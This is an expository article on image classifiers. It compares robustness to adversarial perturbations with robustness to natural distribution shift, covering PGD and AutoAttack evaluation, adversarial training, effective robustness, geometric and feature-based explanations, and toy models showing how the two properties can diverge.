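# Evidence that adversarial robustness and robustness to natural distribution shift come apart

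## Two kinds of robustness and how each is measured

An image classifier is a program that assigns each picture one label from a fixed list. Much of the research on how classifiers fail uses ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs in 1,000 classes. Developers train a classifier on one part of ImageNet and test it on 50,000 other photographs from the same collection. The share it labels correctly is its clean accuracy. Clean accuracy predicts performance in use only if the new pictures come from the same kind of source.

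An image classifier can fail because an attacker has changed a picture, too slightly for a person to notice, in a way chosen to make the classifier give the wrong label. Researchers call the changed picture an adversarial example. A classifier can also fail without an attacker, when the pictures it is used on differ from those it was trained on. For example, a chair may be lying on its side, the background may be unusual, or a lighthouse may be drawn as a cartoon. This is called a natural distribution shift. In both cases the classifier mislabels a picture that a person finds easy, but researchers disagree about whether the two failures are one weakness with one cure. Most of the disagreement is about measurements.

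### Accuracy against an attacker

Write D for the source of the ordinary pictures, x for a picture (a long list of pixel values between 0 and 1), y for its correct label and f for the classifier. The attacker adds a change δ to x, and a rule limits how big δ may be. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, call the resulting set of permitted pictures the threat model: everything within a distance ε of the original. Adversarial robustness is the accuracy that remains when the attacker makes the worst permitted change to each picture:

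adversarial accuracy = 1 − average over (x, y) from D of { max over ‖δ‖ₚ ≤ ε of err(f(x + δ), y) }

Here err is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one. A picture counts as correct only if no permitted change would make the model mislabel it. Some papers write the worst case outside the average, as Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) do in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*. Taken literally, that formula would require the attacker to use the same change on every picture, but in practice the attacker can choose a new change for each one.

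The subscript p indicates the norm used to measure the size of δ. The L-infinity norm is the largest change to any single pixel value, so a budget of 4/255 lets the attacker move every value by up to 4 of its 255 steps. The L2 norm is the Euclidean length of δ over all pixel values, and the L1 norm is the sum of the absolute changes. Budgets in different norms cannot be compared directly. A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels, a common input size, has 150,528 values. Moving all of them by 4/255 gives an L2 length of about 6, whereas an L2 budget of 0.5, spread evenly, moves each value by a third of one step.

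Nobody can try every permitted change, so researchers search for a bad one. The standard search is projected gradient descent (PGD), which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, proposed as the strongest attack that uses only gradients. The attacker starts at the picture, or at a random point within the budget, and computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, which gives the direction in which the classifier's error grows fastest. A small step follows in that direction. If the step has left the permitted region, the attacker moves back to the nearest permitted point, and the cycle repeats:

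xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, xₜ, y)) )

θ stands for the model's weights, L for the loss, α for the step size and Π for the return to the permitted region. The sign function belongs to the L-infinity version, where each pixel value takes a full step up or down. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, whose comparison of 204 ImageNet models later sections return to, ran 100 steps per picture. Their L-infinity budgets were 0.5/255 and 2/255, and the steps together could cover three times the budget.

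PGD needs white-box access, meaning access to the model's weights, to compute the gradient. A black-box attacker can only submit pictures and see the model's outputs, or build the attack on a substitute model and hope that it also works on the target. Measured accuracy depends heavily on how much the attacker knows. The model that Mądry and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes, kept an accuracy of 46% against white-box PGD and about 64% against black-box attacks. Robustness is defined by the worst change, which a badly informed attacker may miss, so white-box figures are the ones to compare.

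A failed search for an adversarial example doesn't prove that none exists, because a better search might have found one. Measured adversarial accuracy is therefore an upper limit on the true accuracy, and many published figures turned out to be far too high. Croce and Hein traced part of the problem to PGD's fixed step size and the cross-entropy loss it usually uses. When a model puts nearly all its probability on the right class, the gradient of this loss rounds to zero, which leaves PGD with no direction to follow. They showed this on a published CIFAR-10 defence by dividing the model's raw scores by a constant, which restored the gradients without changing any predicted labels. PGD then gave a lower and much more accurate estimate of robustness.

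Their remedy, AutoAttack, is a fixed set of four attacks with nothing to tune:

- a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size
- the same search aimed at particular wrong classes, with a loss that ignores the scale of the scores
- the Fast Adaptive Boundary attack, a different white-box method
- Square Attack, a black-box method with 5,000 queries per picture

AutoAttack counts a picture as robustly classified only if the model classifies it correctly under all four attacks. On more than 50 models from 35 papers, it gave a lower robust accuracy than the papers had reported in all but two cases, and for 13 models the accuracy was lower by more than 10%. It has since become the common way to measure adversarial robustness. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) used it to build *RobustBench*, a public leaderboard of robust models, and papers still use it. *Reducing information dependency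 does not cause training data privacy* (2026), for example, ran it on 1,024 validation images per model. Taori and colleagues used plain PGD, so their adversarial accuracy figures are probably somewhat too high.

The same search also serves as a training method. Ordinary training adjusts the weights to lower the average loss on pictures as they are. In adversarial training, which Mądry and colleagues put into its standard form, the aim is

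minimise over θ: average over (x, y) from D of { max over permitted δ of L(θ, x + δ, y) }

At each step, adversarial training uses PGD to attack the current batch of pictures with the current weights, then updates the weights to lower the loss on the attacked pictures. Old attacks become less effective as the weights change, so each step needs new ones, and training takes several times as much computation. When Croce and Hein wrote in 2020, adversarial training was one of the few defences that nobody had defeated.

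### Accuracy on a second distribution

Robustness to natural shift needs no attacker, only a second source of labelled pictures, D′:

shifted accuracy = 1 − average over (x, y) from D′ of err(f(x), y)

Robustness to natural distribution shift is ordinary accuracy on data from a different distribution. *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) trains models on data from one distribution, D, then tests them on fresh samples from D and from a shifted distribution, D′.

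Adversarial robustness takes a maximum over tiny changes to an image, while natural-shift robustness takes an average over changes that are large in pixel terms. Two photographs of the same breed of dog differ by far more than 4/255 at most points, even where a person would call the shift between two photo collections slight. The definitions don't tie one measure to the other. A classifier could give a constant label throughout a small ball around every photograph and be useless on sketches, or it could be excellent on sketches while nearly every picture has a wrong label somewhere within its ball. Whether the two go together in practice depends on how networks learn, and it takes experiments to find out. General theory offers little help because the known guarantees bound the gap between accuracy on D and accuracy on D′ by a distance between the two distributions, and Miller and colleagues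 describe these bounds as loose.

Taori and colleagues call a shift natural if the test pictures are unmodified, and synthetic if somebody altered existing pictures to test robustness. The mildest natural shift in common use is ImageNetV2. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, collected new pictures from the photo site Flickr, repeating the original procedure as closely as they could, including the instructions for the people who checked the labels. Models still lost 11 to 14 points of accuracy. Keeping only the easiest candidate pictures restored the original accuracies almost exactly, so the new set seems to be slightly harder and otherwise much the same.

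Other test sets depart further from ImageNet. *ObjectNet* (Barbu, Mayo and colleagues) uses photographs that paid workers took of objects in their own homes, with the background, rotation and camera angle chosen at random. Classifiers' performance fell by 40 to 45% on these photographs. *The Many Faces of Robustness* (Hendrycks, Dorundo and colleagues, 2020) introduced ImageNet-R, a collection of paintings, toys, embroidery and other renditions, which the instructions for the original ImageNet had excluded. *Learning Robust Global Representations by Penalizing Local Predictive Power* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2019) introduced ImageNet-Sketch, a set of sketches, to test classifiers without the colour and texture they rely on.

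Three kinds of test set do not fit neatly into either category. One is ImageNet-A, a set of unaltered photographs that Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019) called adversarial in *Natural Adversarial Examples*. They downloaded photographs in bulk and kept those that a ResNet-50, a standard network, misclassified. Of 81,413 dragonfly photographs, 8,925 passed this filter, and 80 remained after further thinning and selection by hand. People label about 90% of ImageNet-A correctly. The selection is adversarial, but it was done only once and against one model, whereas a real attacker starts again with each new model.

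The two video sets resemble an adversarial attack more closely. In *Do Image Classifiers Generalize Across Time?*, Shankar, Dave and colleagues (2019) took one frame from each video (the anchor) and up to ten frames on either side, and four annotators removed neighbours that looked different from the anchor. A classifier gets credit for a video only if it labels every remaining frame correctly. Like adversarial robustness, this measures the worst case over small changes, but the changes are natural ones captured on video. Shankar and colleagues point out that the two measures would be identical if the set of neighbouring frames were the whole Lp ball around the anchor. So if adversarial training helps with any natural shift, one would most expect it to help on these video sets.

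Hendrycks and Dietterich built ImageNet-C by adding synthetic noise, blur, weather and digital defects such as heavy JPEG compression to the ImageNet validation images. They define corruption robustness as average accuracy over these corruptions, rather than accuracy on the worst one. Scores from different papers may not be comparable, because Hendrycks and Dietterich divide a model's errors by those of AlexNet, an early network, while *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?* (2024) reports the plain mean accuracy over 19 corruptions.

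| Test set | What changes | Size | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNetV2 | New photographs, same collection procedure | 10,000 images, 1,000 classes | Average |
| ObjectNet | Background, rotation and viewpoint | 50,000 images, 313 classes (113 shared with ImageNet) | Average |
| ImageNet-A | Only photographs that a ResNet-50 got wrong | 7,500 images, 200 classes | Average |
| ImageNet-R | Paintings, toys, embroidery and other renditions | 30,000 images, 200 classes | Average |
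| ImageNet-Sketch | Sketches instead of photographs | Similar in scale to the ImageNet validation set, 1,000 classes | Average |
| ImageNet-Vid-Robust | Neighbouring video frames | 1,109 anchor frames, 30 broad classes | Worst frame |
| YTBB-Robust | Neighbouring frames of YouTube videos | 2,030 anchor frames, 24 broad classes | Worst frame |
| ImageNet-C (synthetic) | Noise, blur, weather, digital defects | 15 corruptions at 5 strengths, on the ImageNet validation images | Average |

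### Taking clean accuracy out of the comparison

Taori and colleagues use a pair of hypothetical classifiers to show that accuracy on a shifted test set depends on both how good a classifier is in general and how well it withstands the shift. The first classifier drops from 80% accuracy on the clean test set to 75% on the shifted one, while the second drops from 90% to 76%. The second is one point more accurate on the shifted images, but they consider the first more robust because it loses only 5 points, compared with 14 for the second.

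Accuracy on shifted data reflects both clean accuracy and robustness, and this mixing is severe for adversarially trained models because adversarial training lowers clean accuracy. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared the 30 ImageNet models on RobustBench with normally trained models of the same architectures. The robust models average 73.1% clean accuracy, 8.5 points below their normally trained counterparts, and 46.7% accuracy under AutoAttack with a budget of 4/255. A model that much worse on ordinary photographs will also be worse on ObjectNet or ImageNetV2, whatever its robustness. Someone who looked only at shifted accuracy could easily conclude that adversarial training damages robustness to natural shift when it had only produced a less accurate classifier.

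What makes a correction possible is that ordinary models follow a regular pattern. Recht and colleagues found that accuracy on ImageNetV2 is close to a straight-line function of accuracy on ImageNet:

new accuracy = 1.11 × original accuracy − 20.2 points

ResNet-152 scores 78.3% on ImageNet, so the line predicts 66.7% on ImageNetV2, and its measured accuracy there was 67.0%. If the pair of models above had been tested on ImageNetV2, and if the line held up to 90% ImageNet accuracy, the expected accuracies would be 68.6% for the first model and 79.7% for the second. The first would then be 6.4 points above its expected accuracy and the second 3.7 points below.

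A straight line in plain percentages does go wrong towards the ends. For an older kind of classifier with 35.1% on ImageNet it gives 18.8%, and the classifier actually reached 24.1%. Accuracy cannot go below 0 or above 100, so no sloping line can hold everywhere. Taori and colleagues therefore fit the line on a logit scale:

logit(β(x)) = a · logit(x) + b, where logit(p) = ln(p / (1 − p))

β(x) is the baseline, the shifted accuracy to expect from an ordinary model with clean accuracy x, and a and b are the fitted slope and intercept. The logit stretches the scale near its ends: the step from 98% to 99%, which halves the errors, is about 18 times as long as the step from 50% to 51%. Only standard models enter the fit, meaning models with no special robustness measure and no training data beyond ImageNet. There were 78 of these. The fit can be remarkably tight. With the closely related probit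 scale, Miller and colleagues report an R² of 0.996 for 219 models on ImageNetV2, where 1 would be a perfect line.

Effective robustness is the distance of a model f from this baseline. With acc₁ for clean and acc₂ for shifted accuracy,

ρ(f) = acc₂(f) − β(acc₁(f))

An ordinary model has a ρ of about zero. The measure applies to attacks and corruptions as well as natural shifts, so Taori and colleagues could check whether models that beat the baseline on one kind of test also beat it on another.

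All this depends on a trend, and some shifts have none. Miller and colleagues tested models that were 95% accurate on tissue images from the hospitals that supplied their training data. On images from a new hospital, the same models' accuracy ranged from about 50%, which is chance, to 95%. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, showed that noisy data combined with irrelevant features can reverse the trend. On ImageNet-A, the trend bends at the accuracy of the ResNet-50 used to filter the images, so the baseline needs two separate lines.

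Even with a good baseline, a high ρ can come from an intervention that nobody should want. Suppose that some training method lowers clean accuracy a great deal and shifted accuracy a little less than the baseline predicts. Its ρ is positive, and yet the user would have been better off with the original model on both kinds of picture. Taori and colleagues therefore add relative robustness, which compares a model f′ that received the intervention with the same model f without it:

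τ(f′) = acc₂(f′) − acc₂(f)

Adversarial training shows why τ matters as well as ρ. For ResNet-50 models on ImageNet-Vid-Robust, it gave an average ρ of +4.3 points and an average τ of −8.5 points. The adversarially trained models were steadier from frame to frame than ordinary models of the same clean accuracy, but they still got fewer videos right than a plain ResNet-50. τ alone is also misleading, because anything that improves a classifier overall raises it, so a useful intervention needs both ρ and τ to be positive.

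Hendrycks, Dorundo and colleagues tested one such intervention. They trained a ResNet-50 on pictures distorted by DeepAugment, which passes them through a second network with randomly disturbed weights, and by AugMix, which blends simple edits at random. Clean accuracy on the 200 classes of ImageNet-R went from 92.1% to 92.0%, while accuracy on the renditions rose from 36.1% to 46.8%. That is a τ of 10.7 points, and ρ should be about the same because clean accuracy barely changed. Taori and colleagues measured ρ at 10.2 points.

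## The view that both failures have one cause

Adversarial examples and errors on shifted data could come from the same weakness. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) made the clearest argument for this view in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*. They pointed out that networks that label clean photographs well still make many mistakes when random noise is added. Given those mistakes, simple geometry implies that we should expect to find a misclassified image very close to the clean one. This would explain why a change nobody can see can make an accurate network fail, which had baffled many researchers.

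### Why errors in noise imply an error close by

Every possible picture of a given size is a point in a space with one dimension per pixel value. The error set E contains all the points that the classifier mislabels. Corruption robustness depends on how much of the space around a clean picture belongs to E, and adversarial robustness depends on the distance from the clean picture to the nearest point in E.

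These two quantities could differ greatly if the error set had an arbitrary shape. A thin spike of errors could almost touch the picture yet fill almost none of the space around it. Ford and colleagues therefore assume that near an ordinary picture, E is roughly a half-space, meaning everything on the far side of a flat boundary. This is exactly true for a linear classifier with two classes. They also assume that noise never changes the correct label.

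Take a correctly classified picture x₀. Let r be its distance from the boundary and w the direction, of length 1, that leads straight there. Now add Gaussian noise z, which shifts each pixel value independently with standard deviation σ. The noisy picture is an error if the noise carries it at least r in the direction w, that is, if w·z ≥ r. Gaussian noise has the same spread in every direction, so w·z follows a one-dimensional normal distribution with standard deviation σ, however many pixels the picture has. With Φ for the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution, the error rate in noise is

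μ = Φ(−r/σ)

and solving for the distance gives

r = −σ · Φ⁻¹(μ)

Φ⁻¹(μ) is negative whenever μ is below one half, so the distance comes out positive.

The length of the noise depends on the number of pixel values, n, although n does not appear in this formula. The squared length of z is a sum of n terms that average σ² each, so a typical noisy picture lies about σ√n from the original. For a colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels, n is 150,528, and noise with σ = 0.1 has a length of about 38.8. Suppose the classifier gets 1% of such noisy pictures wrong. Φ⁻¹(0.01) is −2.33, so the nearest error is at a distance of 0.23, and the typical noisy picture is about 167 times as far away. The noise moves pixel values by about 25 of their 255 steps, which anyone can see. The change that reaches the nearest error, if spread evenly, would move each value by less than a sixth of a step.

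Ford and colleagues do the same calculation for CIFAR-10 pictures, which have 3,072 values. The noise has a length of 5.54, while the nearest error is only 0.23 from the original picture, 24 times closer. In a space of three dimensions, the noise would have a length of about 0.17, and the nearest error would lie beyond the typical noisy point. So the number of dimensions explains the large gap between visible noise and invisible attack, without any odd feature of the network.

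The formula also shows why nearby errors are so hard to remove. If the error rate at σ = 0.1 falls from 1% to one in a million, the distance to the nearest error grows only from 0.23 to 0.48. Even at the very heavy noise level of σ = 0.6, Ford and colleagues calculate that the error rate would have to be below 10⁻¹⁵ before the nearest error was more than 5.0 away. By the same arithmetic, augmentation methods such as AugMix and DeepAugment should move adversarial examples only slightly farther away, and only if they reduce errors in Gaussian noise.

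Earlier work had already given good evidence that boundaries are nearly flat. In *Robustness of classifiers*, Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016) studied an attacker who may use only m randomly chosen directions out of d. They proved that if the boundary curves little enough, this attacker has to move an input about √(d/m) times as far to cross it as an attacker who can use every direction. With 1% of the directions, that is only ten times as far. For four networks of the time, on handwritten digits, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, the ratio of measured to predicted distance averaged between 1.00 and 1.10, even when the attacker had just 1% of the directions.

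### How well the prediction holds

Ford and colleagues tested the formula on individual test images. For each image, they found the σ at which the model misclassified 1% of noisy copies, then used PGD to search for the nearest error. The formula predicts that this error should be 2.33σ away. For most images the distance was close to that, in both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet models, whether they were trained on clean or noisy images. The adversarially trained CIFAR-10 model deviated most from the prediction, with errors farther away than its performance in noise would suggest. They could not test this on ImageNet because no openly available ImageNet model had substantial adversarial robustness at the time.

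In one of their examples, the network labelled 0.1% of the noisy copies of an ImageNet panda photograph as miniature poodles at σ = 0.08. The formula puts the nearest poodle error at a distance of 0.246, which roughly fits the 0.189 found by an attack aimed at that class. But an attack that was free to pick any wrong class found an "indri", a kind of lemur, at 0.024. If the boundary there were flat, the network would label about 38% of the noisy copies as indris. So either noise fools the network about this panda very often, or the boundary in that direction isn't flat. One picture can't overturn the pattern across the test set, but it suggests that an attacker can sometimes find an error much closer than the half-space estimate.

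Part of the argument holds for an error set of any shape, because it rests on the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, a theorem from 1975. If a share μ of the noisy copies of a picture are errors, with μ below one half, then at least half of the copies have an error within a distance of −σ · Φ⁻¹(μ). Errors are as far away as the theorem allows when the error set is a half-space. Ford and colleagues drew 1,000 noisy copies of each test picture, attacked each copy with 200 steps of PGD, and found that all five of their models were close to this limit. A model at the limit can increase the distance from noisy pictures to errors only by making fewer mistakes in noise, which is mostly what adversarial training had done on CIFAR-10.

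The theorem is about noisy pictures, but an attacker normally starts from a clean one. The adversarially trained model that Mądry and colleagues built for MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, shows that this difference matters. It resists small changes well, but in Gaussian noise with σ = 0.3 its accuracy is 78.2%, compared with 96.9% for an ordinary model. It seems to have learned to round each pixel to black or white, which cancels small changes and makes the boundary far from flat. Ford and colleagues treat the model as a special case, but it is still a working network in which the two kinds of robustness moved in opposite directions.

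If the two are linked, training against one should help with the other. Ford and colleagues checked this on CIFAR-10-C, the CIFAR-10 counterpart of ImageNet-C. They compared an ordinary network, an adversarially trained one and one trained on pictures with Gaussian noise of up to σ = 0.1. Accuracy in per cent, averaged over five strengths, was:

| Corruption | Ordinary training | Adversarial training | Training on noise |
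|---|---|---|---|
| Shot noise | 59.3 | 82.8 | 91.8 |
| Glass blur | 51.1 | 80.2 | 79.6 |
| Pixelation | 74.0 | 85.3 | 89.0 |
| Fog | 90.4 | 72.7 | 71.5 |
| Contrast | 92.2 | 77.0 | 58.9 |
| Whole benchmark | 76.3 | 80.9 | 81.2 |

The average results support the single-cause view, and so does the reverse test, in which training on noise moderately improved robustness to attack. But on fog and contrast, both methods did much worse than ordinary training. At the most severe contrast setting, adversarial training lowered accuracy from 85.7% to 55.3%. Ford and colleagues acknowledge this and call the relationship for corruptions other than noise "more complicated". Their geometric argument applies to Gaussian noise and gives no reason to expect a gain on fog.

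Ford and colleagues also tested several published ImageNet defences, including JPEG compression and random resizing, that other researchers had already shown to be ineffective because they only hid the gradients that attackers follow. None of them improved accuracy in Gaussian noise. If both failures have one cause, a defence that leaves the error set unchanged should not improve accuracy in noise. Ford and colleagues therefore recommended that anyone who proposes a defence also report results on benchmarks such as ImageNet-C.

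### Features that predict well and break easily

The half-space argument starts from the fact that networks make mistakes in noise but does not explain why, as Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) point out in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*. Their explanation is that photographs contain patterns that people cannot see but that predict the label very reliably, and a network trained only for accuracy will use any pattern that improves its accuracy.

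They make this precise for a task with two labels, y = +1 and y = −1. A feature g is any function that turns a picture into a number, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. It is useful if it goes with the label on average:

average over (x, y) from D of { y · g(x) } > 0

It is robustly useful if this remains true after an attacker has made the worst permitted change:

average over (x, y) from D of { min over permitted δ of y · g(x + δ) } > 0

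A useful non-robust feature helps a model classify ordinary pictures, but an attacker can change a picture so that the feature points to the wrong label. The loss in ordinary training does not distinguish such a feature from an equally predictive robust one, like the shape of an ear.

To show that networks use such features, Ilyas and colleagues trained a network on pictures whose labels all look wrong. They began with an ordinary network and its training pictures. For each picture, they picked a target class at random and used PGD to make a tiny change, with an L2 budget of 0.5 on CIFAR-10, so that the network would assign the picture to that class. They then stored the changed picture under the target label, so a picture of a normal-looking dog might be labeled "cat". They trained a new network on this set alone and tested it on unmodified test pictures with their correct labels.

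The network reached 63.3% accuracy on CIFAR-10, where guessing gives 10% and normal training gives 95.3%. On Restricted ImageNet, a version of ImageNet with nine broad animal classes, it reached 87.9%, against 96.6% for normal training. The visible content of the training pictures was unrelated to their labels, so the network must have learned nearly everything from the tiny changes to the pictures, and what it learned also applied to real photographs.

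One possible flaw is that the changes might carry a little visible information about the target class, and a follow-up analysis that Ilyas and colleagues cite did find a small leak of this kind. A second version of the experiment addressed this by always using the next class in the list as the target, so every picture labeled "cat" showed the same wrong kind of animal. A network that relied on visible features would then be systematically wrong on the test set, but accuracy was still 43.7% on CIFAR-10 and 64.4% on Restricted ImageNet.

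Ilyas and colleagues also ran the reverse experiment, building a training set that kept, as far as possible, only the features an adversarially trained network used. They made each new picture by adjusting the pixels of a random photograph until the network's last internal layer responded as it did to the original picture. Ordinary training on the new set gave 85.4% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 48.2% under attack with an L2 budget of 0.25. Under the same attack, ordinary training on the original pictures gives 4.5% and adversarial training gives 82.5%. Changing only the data therefore recovered more than half of what adversarial training achieves at that budget.

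The result also holds outside everyday photographs. In *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images*, Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026) repeated the relabelling experiment on five sets of small medical images. Networks trained only on the relabelled images scored well above chance on all five. On tissue slides, for example, they scored 59.2%, compared with 11% for chance.

How much adversarial vulnerability these features account for is still an open question. Ilyas and colleagues never claimed that they account for all of it, and they cite deliberately constructed adversarial examples from which a new network learns nothing useful. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls such cases "adversarial bugs" and distinguishes them from attacks that use non-robust features.

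Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, offer a different mechanism. In superposition, a network stores more features than it has dimensions, so the features overlap and interfere slightly with one another. The interference is normally small, but an attacker can make many small effects add up. In small artificial networks, more superposition made attacks more effective, and adversarial training reduced superposition. For a full-size network, they had only indirect evidence, and only for adversarial training's effect on superposition. They can also explain the relabelling result, because on their view an attack activates a mixture of useful features. The two explanations have different implications for natural shift. If the fragile patterns are in the photographs, photographs from a new source may well lack them, but if the weakness comes from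 how the network stores its features, there is no particular reason to expect new photographs to make the interference add up as an attacker would.

### From noise to new photographs

Neither 2019 paper tested natural shift. Ford and colleagues write about "distributional shift", but they tested only synthetic shifts. Ilyas and colleagues measured accuracy on test images from the same source as the training data.

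If changing each pixel by a fraction of a step can reverse a pattern, the pattern may not survive a different camera or file format either. A network that relies on such patterns should then lose accuracy under natural shift, and adversarial training, which discourages their use, should reduce the loss. *Improving Out-of-Distribution Generalization by Adversarial Training with Structured Priors* (2022) describes the idea behind much of this work, which is that shifted data can be regarded as a large perturbation of the training data.

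Yi, Hou and colleagues (2021), in *Improved OOD Generalization via Adversarial Training and Pre-training*, turned the idea into a theorem. They measure a shift by the Wasserstein distance, which is small if moving individual pictures a little can turn one distribution into the other. In the strictest version, a shift of size r requires no picture to move by more than r. A model whose loss barely changes when its training pictures move by up to 2r will then have a similar loss on every distribution within r of the original, up to an error that shrinks as the number of training pictures grows.

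The theorem from Yi and colleagues is sound, but it comes close to assuming what the wider view needs to show. It covers shifts that make a small change to each picture, which is what adversarial training protects against. Yi and colleagues say that it does not apply to ImageNet-R, where most pixels differ. The term for the number of training pictures is also so large at the size of real images that the theorem indicates the direction of the effect but gives no usable figure.

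The half-space formula does not apply to new photographs either. It works because Gaussian noise moves a picture by about σ in every direction, including the direction of the nearest error. A new photograph isn't made by adding noise to an old one, so the error rate on new photographs can't replace μ in the formula.

The experiments that support this view mostly use synthetic corruptions. On the strongest corruptions in CIFAR-10-C, Yi and colleagues raised average accuracy from 57.8% to between 71.0% and 73.8% with adversarial training, though accuracy on fog and contrast again fell. Mouton and colleagues found larger gains. Adversarial training raised accuracy under corruption from 24.9% to 45.8% on tissue slides and from 27.7% to 60.9% on retinal scans, while clean accuracy fell by 10 to 12 points. It helped on four of their five datasets. The networks that had learned only fragile features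 failed under corruption about as badly as the ordinary ones, which is good evidence that corruptions and attacks can break the same features. Mouton and colleagues note that they did not test natural shifts, such as images from an independent source.

*Natural Jammers* (2026) identifies ordinary, unmodified test photographs on which adversarially trained models do better than standard ones. It traces this to non-robust features that mislead the standard models even without an attacker. This does not establish that adversarially trained models have an advantage under distribution shift, because the photographs come from the usual test set, and some like them would turn up for any two models that make different mistakes.

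The single-cause view, in its original and its extended form, leads to these predictions:

- **Noise and attack.** The distance to the nearest adversarial example follows from the error rate in Gaussian noise, and training that improves one improves the other. Ford and colleagues made this prediction themselves. It held in their CIFAR-10 and ImageNet tests and failed on MNIST.
- **Attack and corruptions.** Adversarial training improves accuracy on corrupted pictures. Ford and colleagues expected this for some types of corruption, and found it for noise and some kinds of blur but not for fog or contrast.
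- **Adversarial training and natural shift.** Adversarially trained models do better on newly collected photographs, with ρ and τ both positive. This is a later extension, and it has a theoretical rival: *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness* (2026) derives conditions under which adversarial perturbations help and others under which they hurt, depending partly on how strongly a spurious feature goes with the label.
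- **Natural shift and attack.** Models that withstand natural shift are harder to attack than ordinary models with the same clean accuracy. This too is an extension. Yi and colleagues come nearest to it when they suggest that pretrained language models cope well with new kinds of text because small changes to the input affect them less.

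## The view that they are separate properties

According to a second view, resistance to attack and accuracy on new kinds of data are separate properties. If we already know a classifier's clean accuracy, also knowing its accuracy under attack doesn't help us predict its accuracy on new photographs. Two made-up classifiers show that this is at least possible.

### Two classifiers with opposite weaknesses

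The task has two labels, y = +1 and y = −1, and every input consists of 10,001 numbers, or features. The first feature stands for the background of a photograph. Its value is +3 or −3, and its sign matches the label in 95% of the training data. The other 10,000 features stand for faint traces of the object. Each equals 0.05 · y plus its own random noise with a standard deviation of 1.

Model A outputs the sign of the background feature, so its clean accuracy is 95%. Model B outputs the sign of the average of the other 10,000 features. The sign of each of these features matches the label only 52% of the time, but averaging 10,000 of them divides the noise by √10,000, which is 100. The average has mean 0.05 · y and standard deviation 0.01, so its mean is five standard deviations from zero on the correct side, and model B makes a mistake about once in 3.5 million inputs.

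If an attacker can move every feature by up to 0.1, model A's accuracy stays at 95%, because turning a 3 into a 2.9 doesn't change its sign. Against model B, the attacker moves all 10,000 features by 0.1 towards the wrong label. For an input with y = +1, this lowers the average from 0.05 to −0.05, while its noise stays at 0.01. Model B is then right on about one in 3.5 million inputs.

In the next case there is no attacker, but the data comes from a new source in which the background matches the label only 50% of the time. Model A does no better than a coin toss. Model B is as accurate as before because it never used the background.

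An adversarial attack exploits many small effects that add up. A natural distribution shift reduces accuracy when a feature the classifier relies on stops correlating with the label. A classifier can have either weakness alone, both, or neither.

The contrast between the two models depends on the norm. In Euclidean length, the nearest error is 3 away from a typical input for model A and about 5 away for model B, so model A is easier to attack with an L2 budget. Increasing the size of the background feature from 3 to 10 restores the contrast. Both models also have perfectly flat boundaries, so the half-space formula of Ford and colleagues is exact for both. In this example, robustness to Gaussian noise is therefore still linked to robustness to L2 attack, but neither is linked to robustness to the shift.

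### Random shifts and chosen ones

Miller and colleagues give a theoretical reason to expect natural shifts and attacks to behave differently. In their simplified model, inputs with label y are centred on μ · y, with normal noise of standard deviation σ in each of d dimensions. A shift moves the centre from μ to αμ + βΔ and changes the standard deviation from σ to γσ. α is the share of the original signal that remains, Δ is a random unit vector, and β is the distance moved in that direction.

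Take any linear classifier whose training did not depend on Δ, and write acc_D for its clean and acc_D′ for its shifted accuracy. With a probability of at least 1 − δ,

| Φ⁻¹(acc_D′) − (α/γ) · Φ⁻¹(acc_D) | ≤ (β/γσ) · √(2 ln(2/δ) / d)

Φ⁻¹ converts the accuracies to the probit scale. The right-hand side shrinks as the number of directions grows, and it is small for inputs as large as photographs. Shifted accuracy then depends almost entirely on clean accuracy, so two classifiers that do equally well on clean data will do about equally well after the shift, however they were trained.

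In a space with many dimensions, a random direction is nearly perpendicular to any direction fixed beforehand. If the shift Δ is random, only about 1/√d of its length moves an input toward or away from a given classifier's decision boundary, where d is the number of dimensions. An attacker who knows the classifier can point Δ straight at the boundary, so that its whole length moves the input toward it. For a 224 by 224 colour image, this makes the chosen shift about 388 times as effective as a random one of the same length.

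Suppose that α and γ are both 1, β is 3σ, and a classifier has a clean accuracy of 97.7%, so the centre of each class lies two standard deviations on the correct side of the boundary. A random shift typically changes this margin by 0.008 standard deviations, which leaves the accuracy at 97.7%. An attacker can choose a shift that reduces the margin by three standard deviations, which lowers the accuracy to 15.9%. Miller and colleagues note that the straight-line trend can break down if an adversary who knows the models picks the shift. They compare this to adversarial robustness, which can vary widely between models with similar clean accuracy.

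The same set-up also shows what makes one classifier easier to attack than another. If θ is the list of a linear classifier's weights and the attacker has an L-infinity budget of ε, a short calculation gives

adversarial accuracy = Φ( (θ·μ − ε‖θ‖₁) / (σ‖θ‖₂) )

where ‖θ‖₁ is the sum of the absolute weights and ‖θ‖₂ their Euclidean length. Setting ε to zero gives the clean accuracy. Of two classifiers with the same clean accuracy, the one with the larger ratio ‖θ‖₁/‖θ‖₂ is more vulnerable. The ratio is 1 for a classifier that uses a single feature, like model A, and 100 for model B. It does not appear in the theorem about random shifts, so adversarial training could change it a great deal without any effect on shifted accuracy.

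This theory covers linear classifiers and normally distributed data, and Miller and colleagues don't present it as a description of real photographs. It also assumes that the shift is unrelated to the features the classifiers use. A change of background that alters model A's only feature violates this assumption. If many networks learn the same spurious feature, a natural shift can hurt all of them at once.

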